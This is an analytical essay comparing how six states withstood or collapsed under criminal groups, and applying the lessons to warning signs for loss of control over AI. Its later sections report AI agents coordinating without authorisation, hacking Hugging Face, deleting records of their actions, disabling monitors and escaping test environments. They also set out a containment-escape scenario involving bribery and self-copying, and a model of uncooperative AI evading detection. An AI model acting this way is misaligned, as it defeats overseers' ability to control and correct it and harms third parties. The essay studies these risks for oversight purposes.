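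| Officials used, sponsored or served the criminals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State threat the group could not tolerate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Truce among rivals | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Vacancy or split at the top of government | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Dependence on foreign force | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Outcome** | Breakdown over policy | Breakdown inside institutions | Breakdown over territory | Contained | Lost one district, then retook it | Undecided |

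Several entries are judgement calls. Jamaica counts as a survival because the national state was never in danger, although containment had failed in Tivoli Gardens. Ecuador's outcome is still uncertain, so Italy and Jamaica are the only examples of survival.

### Conditions found almost everywhere

Ties between officials and criminals took different forms. Jamaica's dons openly delivered votes, while the entry for Ecuador is based on the arrests of judges, police officers and a former prison chief. Closer ties were not associated with worse outcomes. Jamaica's governing party was at least as close to its gang as most Haitian politicians were to theirs, yet the state still retook Tivoli Gardens.

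A more useful question is whether a sponsor can still control the group. Brookings' *Haiti in 2023* warned that the gangs had "slipped the leash" and wanted to dictate their own terms to politicians and police. International Crisis Group's *Haiti's Gangs* (2024) reports that kidnappings rose after the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on suspected sponsors, which suggests that the gangs were replacing lost income. A gang that can replace its sponsor's money no longer has to obey the sponsor. However, Coke also had his own income and still lost to the state.

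Four of the six groups faced a threat they could not tolerate: extradition for Escobar and Coke, long prison sentences in isolation for the Sicilian Mafia, and a foreign police force for Haiti's gangs. These threats help explain why the groups fought when they did, but not who won, since the Mafia and Coke were defeated. Traffickers in Guinea-Bissau faced no comparable threat because they were paying the people who could have threatened them.

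The same kind of threat can also produce different reactions. Before the Gang Suppression Force reached Haiti, Crisis Group warned that the force's arrival could set off violence on the scale of 2024, the Miami Herald reported. When the force came, several members of Viv Ansanm were instead fighting one another, though in *What's behind the recent spike in gang violence in Haiti's capital?* ACLED expected the gangs to save their strength for the full force.

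### Conditions that separate breakdown from survival

Weak enforcement comes closest to distinguishing Haiti and Guinea-Bissau from Jamaica and Ecuador, but only when defined more narrowly than in the table. Jamaica had lost control of a district and Ecuador of its prisons, but both governments could send in soldiers from elsewhere. Haiti had almost nobody to send, while Guinea-Bissau had plenty of soldiers whose commanders were selling protection.

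Colombia does not fit this pattern, because its army and police could hunt down leading traffickers. The best comparison is Italy, where criminals also used bombs to try to change policy. Italy's highest court had just upheld the Mafia convictions, and the police caught Riina within a year of that ruling. Colombian judges had good reason to fear convicting Escobar, and he was still free when he negotiated his surrender. The public also supported the traffickers' demand in Colombia, but not the Mafia's in Italy.

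These comparisons suggest two questions to ask about a state under pressure. Can its courts and prisons convict the criminals' leaders and keep them locked up? And does the government have forces in reserve that the criminals have neither bought nor frightened away? The answer to both was no in Haiti and Guinea-Bissau, and yes in Italy. Colombia had such forces, but its courts and prisons couldn't convict the leaders and hold them. Jamaica had the forces too, and left Coke's trial to the Americans. Ecuador has the forces, but it is doubtful that it can convict the leaders and keep them locked up.

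Before the breakdowns in Haiti and Guinea-Bissau, the top of government was vacant or split, which made breakdown easier because nobody with clear authority could direct the security forces. GI-TOC's *Last Chance?* (2025) argues that political infighting kept giving Haiti's gangs new opportunities after Henry fell from power. On 11 November 2024 the transitional council dismissed Prime Minister Conille. That day and the next, gangs attacked in the capital and fired on commercial aircraft, closing the airport again. By 1 December the attacks had displaced 40,000 people. The timing suggests that the dismissal prompted the attacks, but the gangs had already begun a new offensive in mid-October, so it may only have helped them. In Colombia, the state gave way on policy even though the president's authority was undisputed.

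Truces are harder to interpret, and a truce by itself is a weak warning. Colombia's traffickers had united against the M-19 in 1981, but Medellín and Cali were enemies by 1989. In Guinea-Bissau, Vieira and General Tagme had fought on opposite sides of a civil war before they became partners. Haiti had the clearest case of rivals joining forces. Its gang leaders agreed to stop fighting in July 2023, September 2023, February 2024 and July 2024, but only the February agreement came with a joint attack on the state. The July 2024 truce let residents of Cité Soleil move between neighbourhoods for the first time in months. A joint attack by rivals is a much stronger warning, but it leaves very little time to respond.

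Criminal income may matter a great deal, but nobody has measured it well enough to compare the six countries. By one estimate, the cocaine crossing West Africa was worth more than the annual budgets of many governments there, though local protectors kept only a fraction of it. Criminal income is easier to compare with police pay in Haiti. A checkpoint that took $6,000 a day would collect $180,000 a month, enough to pay 600 junior officers about $300 each. The figures come from different years, but the gap is large enough to show that a gang could cheaply outbid the state for an officer's loyalty.

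Haiti was the only one of the six that depended on a foreign force, so the comparison cannot show whether such dependence is dangerous in general. Haiti's dependence was partly a symptom of weak police, but it also gave the gangs a reason to act before the force arrived. According to Crisis Group, the gangs first fought each other harder in the second half of 2023, apparently to gain territory before the mission came. They united against the mission only later.

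No single list of warning signs would have covered all three breakdowns. Colombia's state was functioning but had very rich enemies, so someone watching for state collapse would have missed the danger. Watching for violence against the state would not have worked in Guinea-Bissau, because traffickers there hardly needed it.

### Enforcement saturation

A weak police force and a truce are more dangerous together than apart, and research on deterrence helps explain why. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) uses the term "enforcement swamping" for what happens when offences rise faster than the resources for punishing them. Each offender then runs a smaller risk, which encourages more people to offend. Other deterrence researchers call the same idea "overload theory". A blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), gives the example of a teacher who can deal with one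 child throwing a spitball, but not with half the class misbehaving.

Kleiman's main example is a car park. A thousand commuters can each pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and the only attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If they all park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, so parking illegally costs $3 on average, less than the $10 fee. If everyone else parks legally, a lone offender is certain to pay $30. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same attendant and the same fine. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, when the expected cost of a ticket equals the $10 fee. Kleiman takes the idea of a tipping point from the economist Thomas Schelling.

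The same reasoning applies to violent crime. Suppose police can punish 10 offenders a month, and people offend when they think the risk of punishment is below 25%.

| Offenders in a month | Risk to each | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Deterred |
| 20 | 50% | Deterred |
| 40 | 25% | Tipping point |
| 50 | 20% | Not deterred |
| 100 | 10% | Not deterred |

A sudden joint attack can succeed even when gradual growth would fail. If 15 people start offending in January, each faces a 67% risk, and they soon give up. If another 15 try each month, 180 people will have tried by the end of the year, each facing the same 67% risk. But if 50 people attack in the same month, the risk to each is only 20%, so they have no reason to stop, and anyone who joins them lowers it further.

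Now suppose that the 50 belong to two rival gangs of 25. A gang that attacks alone would face a 40% risk of punishment, so it doesn't attack. If the two gangs make peace and attack together, the risk falls to 20%. Losing police officers has a similar effect. If the force can punish only five people a month, the tipping point falls from 40 offenders to 20, and either gang could attack without the other. In Haiti both changes were happening at once, with the police shrinking as the gangs moved towards an alliance.

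Once 50 people are offending, police who choose targets at random would need to punish at least 13 a month to restore deterrence. Kleiman's remedy requires fewer punishments because police concentrate on a few offenders at a time. If police warn ten people that they will be punished first, those ten have good reason to stop because punishment is nearly certain. When another ten have stopped for the same reason, only 30 remain, and each faces a 33% risk even if police choose at random. The method works only if offenders hear the warning and believe it. Colombia's focus on Medellín after 1987 gave Cali a similar reason to stay quiet.

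When an illegal trade becomes more profitable, enforcement also achieves more if it comes before the market has grown, as Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) show in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*.

### Where the model fits badly

The police example assumes that capacity stays fixed, that every offender runs the same risk and knows what it is, and that everyone gives up at the same 25%. It also assumes that offenders do not attack the police. Kleiman thinks real offenders are less rational than this. He assumes only that they respond somewhat to the risk of punishment, and he expects them to be slow to notice when it changes. If so, a weakened police force might keep deterring people on its reputation until somebody tests it.

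The most important assumption is that the state's capacity is fixed. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, find that both high-crime and low-crime outcomes arise naturally when authorities choose their resources in advance and cannot readily expand them. Italy and Jamaica could expand theirs by sending soldiers when the police were not enough. This is a reason to treat having a reserve as an important difference between the cases, although it does not prove that the reserve decided the outcome in either country.

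Haiti fits the model best, but imperfectly. The courts were convicting almost nobody well before 2024, so gang members already had little to fear from them. The joint attack overwhelmed the police's ability to defend many places at once. The attackers also reduced police capacity by frightening some officers into staying at home. And gang members followed leaders who had agreed on a plan, whereas Kleiman thinks offenders usually cluster without explicit agreement. He does note that coordinated lawbreaking could swamp even a well-run system.

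In Colombia, a fairly small organisation put pressure on particular judges and politicians. The state knew who its main enemy was, and it was not struggling with too many offenders. The model explains even less about Guinea-Bissau, where the Judicial Police caught traffickers and the officers' superiors released them. More officers would not have solved this, because the presidency would have undone the extra arrests too.

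### Slow and sudden breakdown

The breakdown in Guinea-Bissau has no clear starting date. Officers were already smuggling weapons in the 1990s, and each later step, from a dropped case to a stolen cocaine shipment, looked much like the one before. Although observers had years to notice the problem, no single step stood out as the time to raise the alarm.

Haiti's breakdown was slow at first and then very fast. ACLED recorded gang violence in nearly 70 neighbourhoods in and around the capital in 2021, and the number rose every year. The joint attack then brought down the prime minister in 11 days. Saturation can explain such a jump, because the police can weaken without dramatic effect until the attackers pass the tipping point. But much of the damage came during the slow phase, when the police weakened and the gangs gained territory from which to attack.

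The campaign in Colombia lasted about seven years and escalated in steps, often after a murder or a change in government policy. The state had time to respond, and did so more than once. But officials gradually became less willing to keep defending one law, which is harder to observe from outside than the loss of a police station.

### What observers saw in advance

Many of the signs in Haiti were public. International Crisis Group reported that in late 2022 government officials were already saying the police could not curb the gangs without foreign help. In its *Conflict Watchlist 2024*, ACLED expected gangs to keep attacking the police and shortages of staff and equipment to limit the response. On 5 January 2024, eight weeks before the joint attack, Crisis Group warned that the gangs could unite against the foreign mission. It expected this danger mainly after the mission arrived, but the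 gangs attacked before any Kenyan officers were there.

But other evidence at the time suggested that the gangs were too divided to attack together. The September 2023 pact had collapsed, and the two alliances were fighting harder than before. On 15 January 2024 a dispute over late pay within one gang, Kraze Barye, reportedly killed 63 of its members. Observers could see in advance that the police were weak, but the importance of Henry's trip to Kenya is clear mainly in hindsight.

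There were also useful warnings in Colombia and Guinea-Bissau. Less than a year before Escobar's men began kidnapping prominent Colombians, Rodrigo Losada predicted that the government might yield to attacks on such people. In Guinea-Bissau, the UN Secretary-General was still reporting progress in 2011, nearly four years after police found the traffickers' whiteboard.

The Security Council responded to the signs in Haiti by approving a mission five months before the attack. The response was delayed partly because earlier interventions had brought a cholera outbreak and sexual abuse by peacekeepers, and few governments wanted to join another. Haiti's opposition also feared that foreign police would keep Henry in power.

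Some of the people best placed to act had reasons not to. Politicians who had used gangs had reason to avoid an investigation into who had armed the gangs. By January 2024 the UN sanctions list for Haiti contained five gang leaders and no politicians or businesspeople, because the Security Council could not agree on which ones to add. In Guinea-Bissau, UN officials had to negotiate with the leaders they would have been accusing.

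Long-standing warning signs are also easy to discount. Haitian politicians had hired gunmen for decades without losing control of the capital, so each new report of such ties added little information. People who had lived with the danger for years may have stopped treating it as a warning.

### The limits of six cases

The comparison includes three of the countries because containment failed there, and the other three because their violence was famous. It leaves out countries where similar groups stayed quiet or the state handled them easily. This could make almost any condition look more or less dangerous than it is.

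With so few countries, a condition can also match the outcomes by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each of the seven conditions was present in each country, and Ecuador counted as a survival, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one condition matched the outcomes in all six countries or all but one. The two questions about courts and reserve forces are even less reliable, because they came from looking at these same cases. They need to be tested on countries chosen before anyone looks at their outcomes.

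Poor data make such a test difficult. Crisis Group put Haiti's active police at fewer than 10,000 in early 2024. A few months earlier, the UN panel had estimated that only about 4,000 were available for duty. Estimates of the number of small arms in the country range from about 270,000 to 500,000.

Homicides can even fall while security gets worse. GI-TOC's *Homicides falling, gang pressure rising* links a fall in killings in Haiti to the end of fighting between gangs under the Viv Ansanm alliance. Someone tracking only deaths could therefore mistake a truce between gangs for better security.

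## What the cases suggest about warning signs for rogue AI

In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, the blogger Chris Said (2023) compares an AI system confined to a computer with a drug lord confined to a prison. Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, kept running Mexico's Sinaloa cartel from his cell through deputies outside, bribed almost everyone in the prison and eventually escaped. Said argues that an AI system could similarly do damage by using payments or threats to get people to act for it.

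Said illustrates this with a scenario from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In the scenario, companies give AI systems control of their money, strategy and even physical security because doing so raises profits. One system tries to copy itself so that nobody can shut it down. It bribes or threatens a worker to help, then uses that worker to win over others. Said does not claim to know how likely this is, but he argues that AI companies' security in 2023 was weaker than that of Guzmán's prison. Guzmán could speak to only a few outsiders and could not read the internet, while anyone could talk to an AI system that had read most of it. There was also only one Guzmán, whereas some companies were publishing their models for anyone to copy.

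Guzmán's case is a good reason to doubt that confinement makes a system harmless, but it is weaker evidence that an AI system would behave as he did. He had a cartel before he went to prison, as Escobar did before La Catedral, and his money and gunmen made his bribes and threats credible. An AI system would have to acquire such resources while confined. Guzmán is also one of a small group of prisoners who are famous because they overcame their confinement.

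EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, uses evidence about crime more narrowly. It estimates how much AI misbehaviour developers notice based partly on computer break-ins, about 43% of which victims detected themselves over the past decade. Neither source compares AI with the breakdown of a state. That comparison is an untested inference from the six countries.

### From conditions to questions

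All six countries had ties between criminals and officials, so those ties were almost useless as a warning sign. The wide use of AI by companies and governments is probably a poor warning sign for the same reason. The conditions that varied between countries suggest more specific questions.

| What mattered in the six countries | Question about AI | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
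| Whether sponsors could still cut off a gang's income | Do AI systems have resources of their own? | Money or computing power that the operator cannot freeze |
| Whether the state had forces that criminals had neither bought nor frightened away | Do overseers depend on the systems they oversee? | Checks that people could not repeat without those systems |
| Whether rivals attacked together | Do separate agents act together? | Unauthorised cooperation between agents that should work alone |
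| Whether offenders outnumbered the police's capacity to punish them | Is oversight falling behind? | Misbehaviour that goes unnoticed, or continues after someone notices it |
| Whether anyone had clear authority at the top | Is anyone responsible for responding? | A person or body that can stop the systems and has done so |

It also mattered whether courts could convict criminal leaders and keep them locked up. The nearest equivalent in AI oversight is whether developers can correct a system and make the correction last.

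### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

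The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests.

The counts of agents come from an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

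The agents partly fit the definition of rogue AI. They pursued ends nobody had authorised, but it is less clear that they resisted correction. They did find ways to alter or delete records of their actions, which would make them harder to correct.

### Resources of their own

Haitian politicians lost much of their control over the gangs once the gangs could replace a sponsor's money with ransoms and road tolls. The equivalent for AI would be a system that earns money and uses it to rent computers. The developer could then no longer stop the system by withdrawing money or computers.

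Ånestrand (2025) imagines this happening in 2026 in *AI 2027*, a variation on a better-known scenario of the same name. Someone publishes a capable model, copies of it spread across rented computers, and by November about 100,000 are running without human control. Seven in ten exist to earn money, most of which buys more computing power. November 2026 has passed with no public evidence of anything on that scale. But the scenario was one person's forecast, and a missed date does not show that the process is impossible.

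OpenAI was still supplying the agents' computing power during the July attack, though it may not have fully controlled it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. California sued the company that month, alleging that agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. If these claims are true, the episode is more like G9's seizure of the Varreux fuel terminal than like an independent income, because the agents were using something that somebody else owned and could take back.

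EleutherAI notes that independent evaluators do not think current models can copy themselves and keep running in the outside world without human help. It cites a 2025 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. AI systems probably do not yet have resources of their own, but models have improved a great deal since that test, so newer tests would be better evidence.

### Overseers who depend on AI

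The investigators of the July attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in it, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They had little choice because there was too much to read. Three people each reading one message a minute for eight hours a day would get through 8,640 messages in six days, about an eighth of those on the board, and the agents had also left records of everything else they did.

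The investigators found the model unreliable at this kind of work. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have caught a lie. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks future investigators probably will have one.

Developers also depend on AI to build AI, though it is hard to say how much. Staff at Anthropic report that AI makes them 50% more productive. EleutherAI cites this figure but estimates the real speed-up for AI developers at about 20%, because METR has found that developers overstate the benefit. EleutherAI acknowledges that the size of this discount is a guess.

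This dependence has benefits. In September, OpenAI set teams of agents to test its defences, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. An AI tool that searches records honestly also leaves its overseers better informed, whereas in Guinea-Bissau the soldiers best placed to stop traffickers were selling them protection.

Overseers with no other way of checking would not know if the tool stopped being honest. An observer could therefore ask how much of the checking people could repeat without the tool, at least on a sample. As another safeguard, EleutherAI suggests using older AI systems with longer track records to develop new ones.

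### Agents acting together

Haiti's two gang alliances took five months to go from a failed pact to a joint attack, partly because each feared that the other would seize its streets. OpenAI's agents had no such distrust to overcome, and hundreds were cooperating within days. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. David Rein, a METR researcher who did not work on the investigation, called them a "complex mini-society of AIs", Mother Jones reports. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, but they did not necessarily refuse to.

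A smaller case followed on 20 October. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI counted 36,411 requests to one test address in three hours. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language report on andreyex.ru, gives this account second-hand. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents had similar instructions, so they may have chosen the same target without coordinating.

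Cooperation between AI agents is a weaker warning sign than a joint attack by rival gangs. Something had to change before G9 and G-Pèp would fight on the same side, but copies of one model with related tasks may cooperate from the start. A stronger warning would be unauthorised cooperation between agents from different companies, which Said imagined in 2023, or between an agent and the system that monitors it.

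### Whether oversight is falling behind

Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

Detection was much faster on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI noticed this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is correct, the delay this time came mainly after detection.

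Other evidence suggests that supervision is getting harder. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

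METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring, since they found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors.

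The number of incidents is hard to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued. Not all were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. By 26 September, OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was reviewing its agents' past activity at the time, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents. The number of cocaine seizures in Guinea-Bissau was hard to interpret for the same reason.

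*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%. If the institute repeated the same tests on each new model, a rising rate would be a better warning than a rising number of news reports.

Enforcement saturation applies to AI only in part. In Kleiman's account, offenders become bolder because they notice that the risk of punishment has fallen, and there is little sign that the agents in July were making that calculation. But people can review only so many actions in a day, while a developer can start a thousand more agents in minutes. If a company trusts monitoring software and is willing to pay for it, it can add monitors much faster than Haiti could train police.

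### Who is responsible for responding

AI developers have shown that they can stop training, a kind of control that nobody in Haiti had over the gangs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused training work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. After the September escape, it stopped training its most capable models. It patched software, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

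But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. In July it had also set the limits of the inquiry into its own conduct. METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

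California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, and wants a court to order the company to change its practices. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Whatever its merits, a lawsuit is too slow to stop an attack that lasts two and a half days.

Unclear responsibility also makes false alarms harder to resolve. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact thought superintelligence could be behind them. Investigations pointed to causes such as a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), and officials reported no evidence of an AI attack. A body with the authority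 and skill to establish causes quickly would help with both real and false alarms.

### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of how people might lose control of advanced AI. David Johnston, its main author, presents it as a step towards an early warning system. The model covers the development of new AI systems, work that people now share with existing AI systems.

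It divides the AI systems' part of that work into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each kind tends to produce systems that work the same way. A single system can do both, for instance by cooperating on 95 tasks out of 100.

The result depends mainly on these quantities:

- **Leakage:** 6.2% of the work of people and cooperative systems accidentally produces uncooperative behaviour.
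- **Reproduction:** uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does.
- **Detection and repair:** developers notice half of all uncooperative behaviour and have fixed a little over half of what they notice, so they stop about 28% of it.
- **Evasion:** a unit of uncooperative work is twice as effective at evading detection as a unit of cooperative work is at improving it.
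- **Human share:** people do about five times as much of the work as AI systems today, but their share shrinks as AI grows.

Let *C*, *U* and *H* stand for cooperative, uncooperative and human work, *k* for the leakage rate and *f* for the fraction that developers fix. The amount of new uncooperative work is then

(1 − *f*) × [*k* × (*C* + *H*) + *U*].

Dividing this by total output gives the uncooperative share of what comes next. The table covers three stages, and AI systems do 100 units of work in each.

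| Stage | Human work | Uncooperative AI work | Leaked | Reproduced | Fixed | Uncooperative share of new output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 500 | 5 | 36.9 | 5 | 28% | 5% |
| Human share negligible, nothing else changed | 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 | 28% | 8% |
| Long run | 0 | 25 | 4.7 | 25 | 19% | 25% |

*Calculated from the model's equations and central estimates. Total output is slightly below total work because developers discard some of the work they catch.*

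Today human work dilutes the uncooperative systems, keeping their share at about 5%. When people contribute almost nothing, the share rises to 8% with the same leakage and detection, because uncooperative systems make up more of the workforce and reproduce themselves. As their share grows, they also get better at evading detection, so developers fix less of what they do. The share levels off at about 25%, compared with the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary.

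Failure in the model is smooth, with no single moment when people hand over control. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after AI systems begin to do as much of the work as people, then rises slowly for years. Some simulated failures are much faster. Among those that end with an uncooperative share above 20%, a quarter cross that threshold within about five months of AI systems matching people's share of the work.

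Other paths besides the central one are also plausible. When the researchers drew the uncertain quantities at random, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below 10%. They also found that halving the leakage, tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each, on its own, bring the central path below 10%.

### Good and bad paths that look alike

Developers can observe only the misbehaviour they detect. In the simulations, the rate of detected misbehaviour is a useful but imperfect guide to the outcome. If that rate is no higher than today's when AI systems do as much work as people, the chance of staying below the 10% line rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. When AI systems do five times as much work as people, those chances are 79% and 22%.

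But for every good path in the simulations, there is a bad path whose observed rate of misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. A low observed rate therefore cannot prove that all is well, though a very high one can prove that something is wrong. If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of the work, for example, the true rate must be at least 20%.

A sudden change is easier to see than a gradual one. New uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so the observed rate of misbehaviour jumps before it falls again. When misbehaviour grows slowly, there may be no jump. Guinea-Bissau's slow breakdown was hard to spot for a similar reason.

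EleutherAI found some support for one of the model's predictions. When Anthropic retested its older models with newer methods, the models tended to score worse, although they had not changed. This suggests that earlier tests missed some misbehaviour, and perhaps that today's tests do too.

### What the model assumes

The most serious caveat is that EleutherAI treats all observed misbehaviour as if it passed itself on to later systems. This is not true today, but EleutherAI assumes it because it expects such self-reproduction to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour passed itself on, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%, and the result would no longer be alarming.

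Several other values rest on weak evidence or broad theoretical arguments, and better measurements could overturn them. Leakage is constant in the model, but it might rise if more capable systems take on more ambitious goals. The model also assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work and never spend more on safety when they see trouble. Johnston used AI systems to gather most of the evidence and derive many of the equations, though he made the final judgements.

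Some of the simplifications make the future look safer than it may be. If the opportunities for uncooperative systems to spread vary sharply over time, the proportion of good futures falls from 35% to as low as 20%.

The smoothness is partly a result of the model holding most quantities constant. A sudden rise in leakage would produce an abrupt failure. The model also leaves out the possibility that cooperative systems run out of capacity to suppress uncooperative ones, a limitation EleutherAI lists. Haiti's police ran out of capacity in this way in 2024. The model therefore cannot rule out a sudden collapse like the one in Port-au-Prince.

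### Where the comparison misleads

Traffickers want money and freedom for years, so an observer can roughly predict what they will protect. The agents in July seem to have had a much narrower goal. OpenAI said they were trying to solve the tests, about 200 of which were impossible, according to a security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie. On 18 November the company disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. Someone looking for an AI that behaves like Escobar could easily miss harm that begins with a badly designed test or a side effect of safety training.

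Developers also have powers over AI that no government has over a gang. They can retrain a model, restore an earlier version or switch off every copy they run. Powerful models need a lot of specialised hardware, most of it in data centres with known owners. OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can still use these powers. The powers would be much less effective against copies on computers that the developer did not control. A company that relied on its AI systems for most of its work would also find it expensive to use them.

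The conflict in Colombia lasted about seven years, and the state had several chances to change course. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers within 6 to 12 months. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but if they are even roughly right, AI will leave less time to learn from early failures than criminals usually have.

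Police officers take bribes to get money for themselves and their families, and they stay silent because they fear being killed. An AI monitor has no salary or family, but it may be a copy of the system it is checking, or have had similar training, and so share the same faults without anyone corrupting it. A state can bring in officers from another city whom the local gang has not paid. The equivalent for AI would be to use a monitor with different training, or human reviewers, though the number of human reviewers cannot grow as fast as the number of AI systems.

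The comparison also puts too much of the blame on AI systems. Colombia's traffickers forced a government that was trying to contain them to give way. An AI company makes money from the systems it is supposed to control, and it may weaken its own safeguards to keep up with competitors, without any AI system threatening anyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the July attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has made extensive efforts to address the problem. EleutherAI cites an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose control through ordinary incentives, even if AI systems did what their designers intended. Haiti's politicians, who armed gangs because it helped them win elections, fit this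 pattern better than Escobar's victims do.

Finally, the six countries include at least a few breakdowns and a few survivals to compare. AI has had no breakdown on the scale of a country, so nobody can calculate how often any of these signs comes before one. Developers could start collecting the evidence now by recording near misses and uneventful tests in the same way as attacks.
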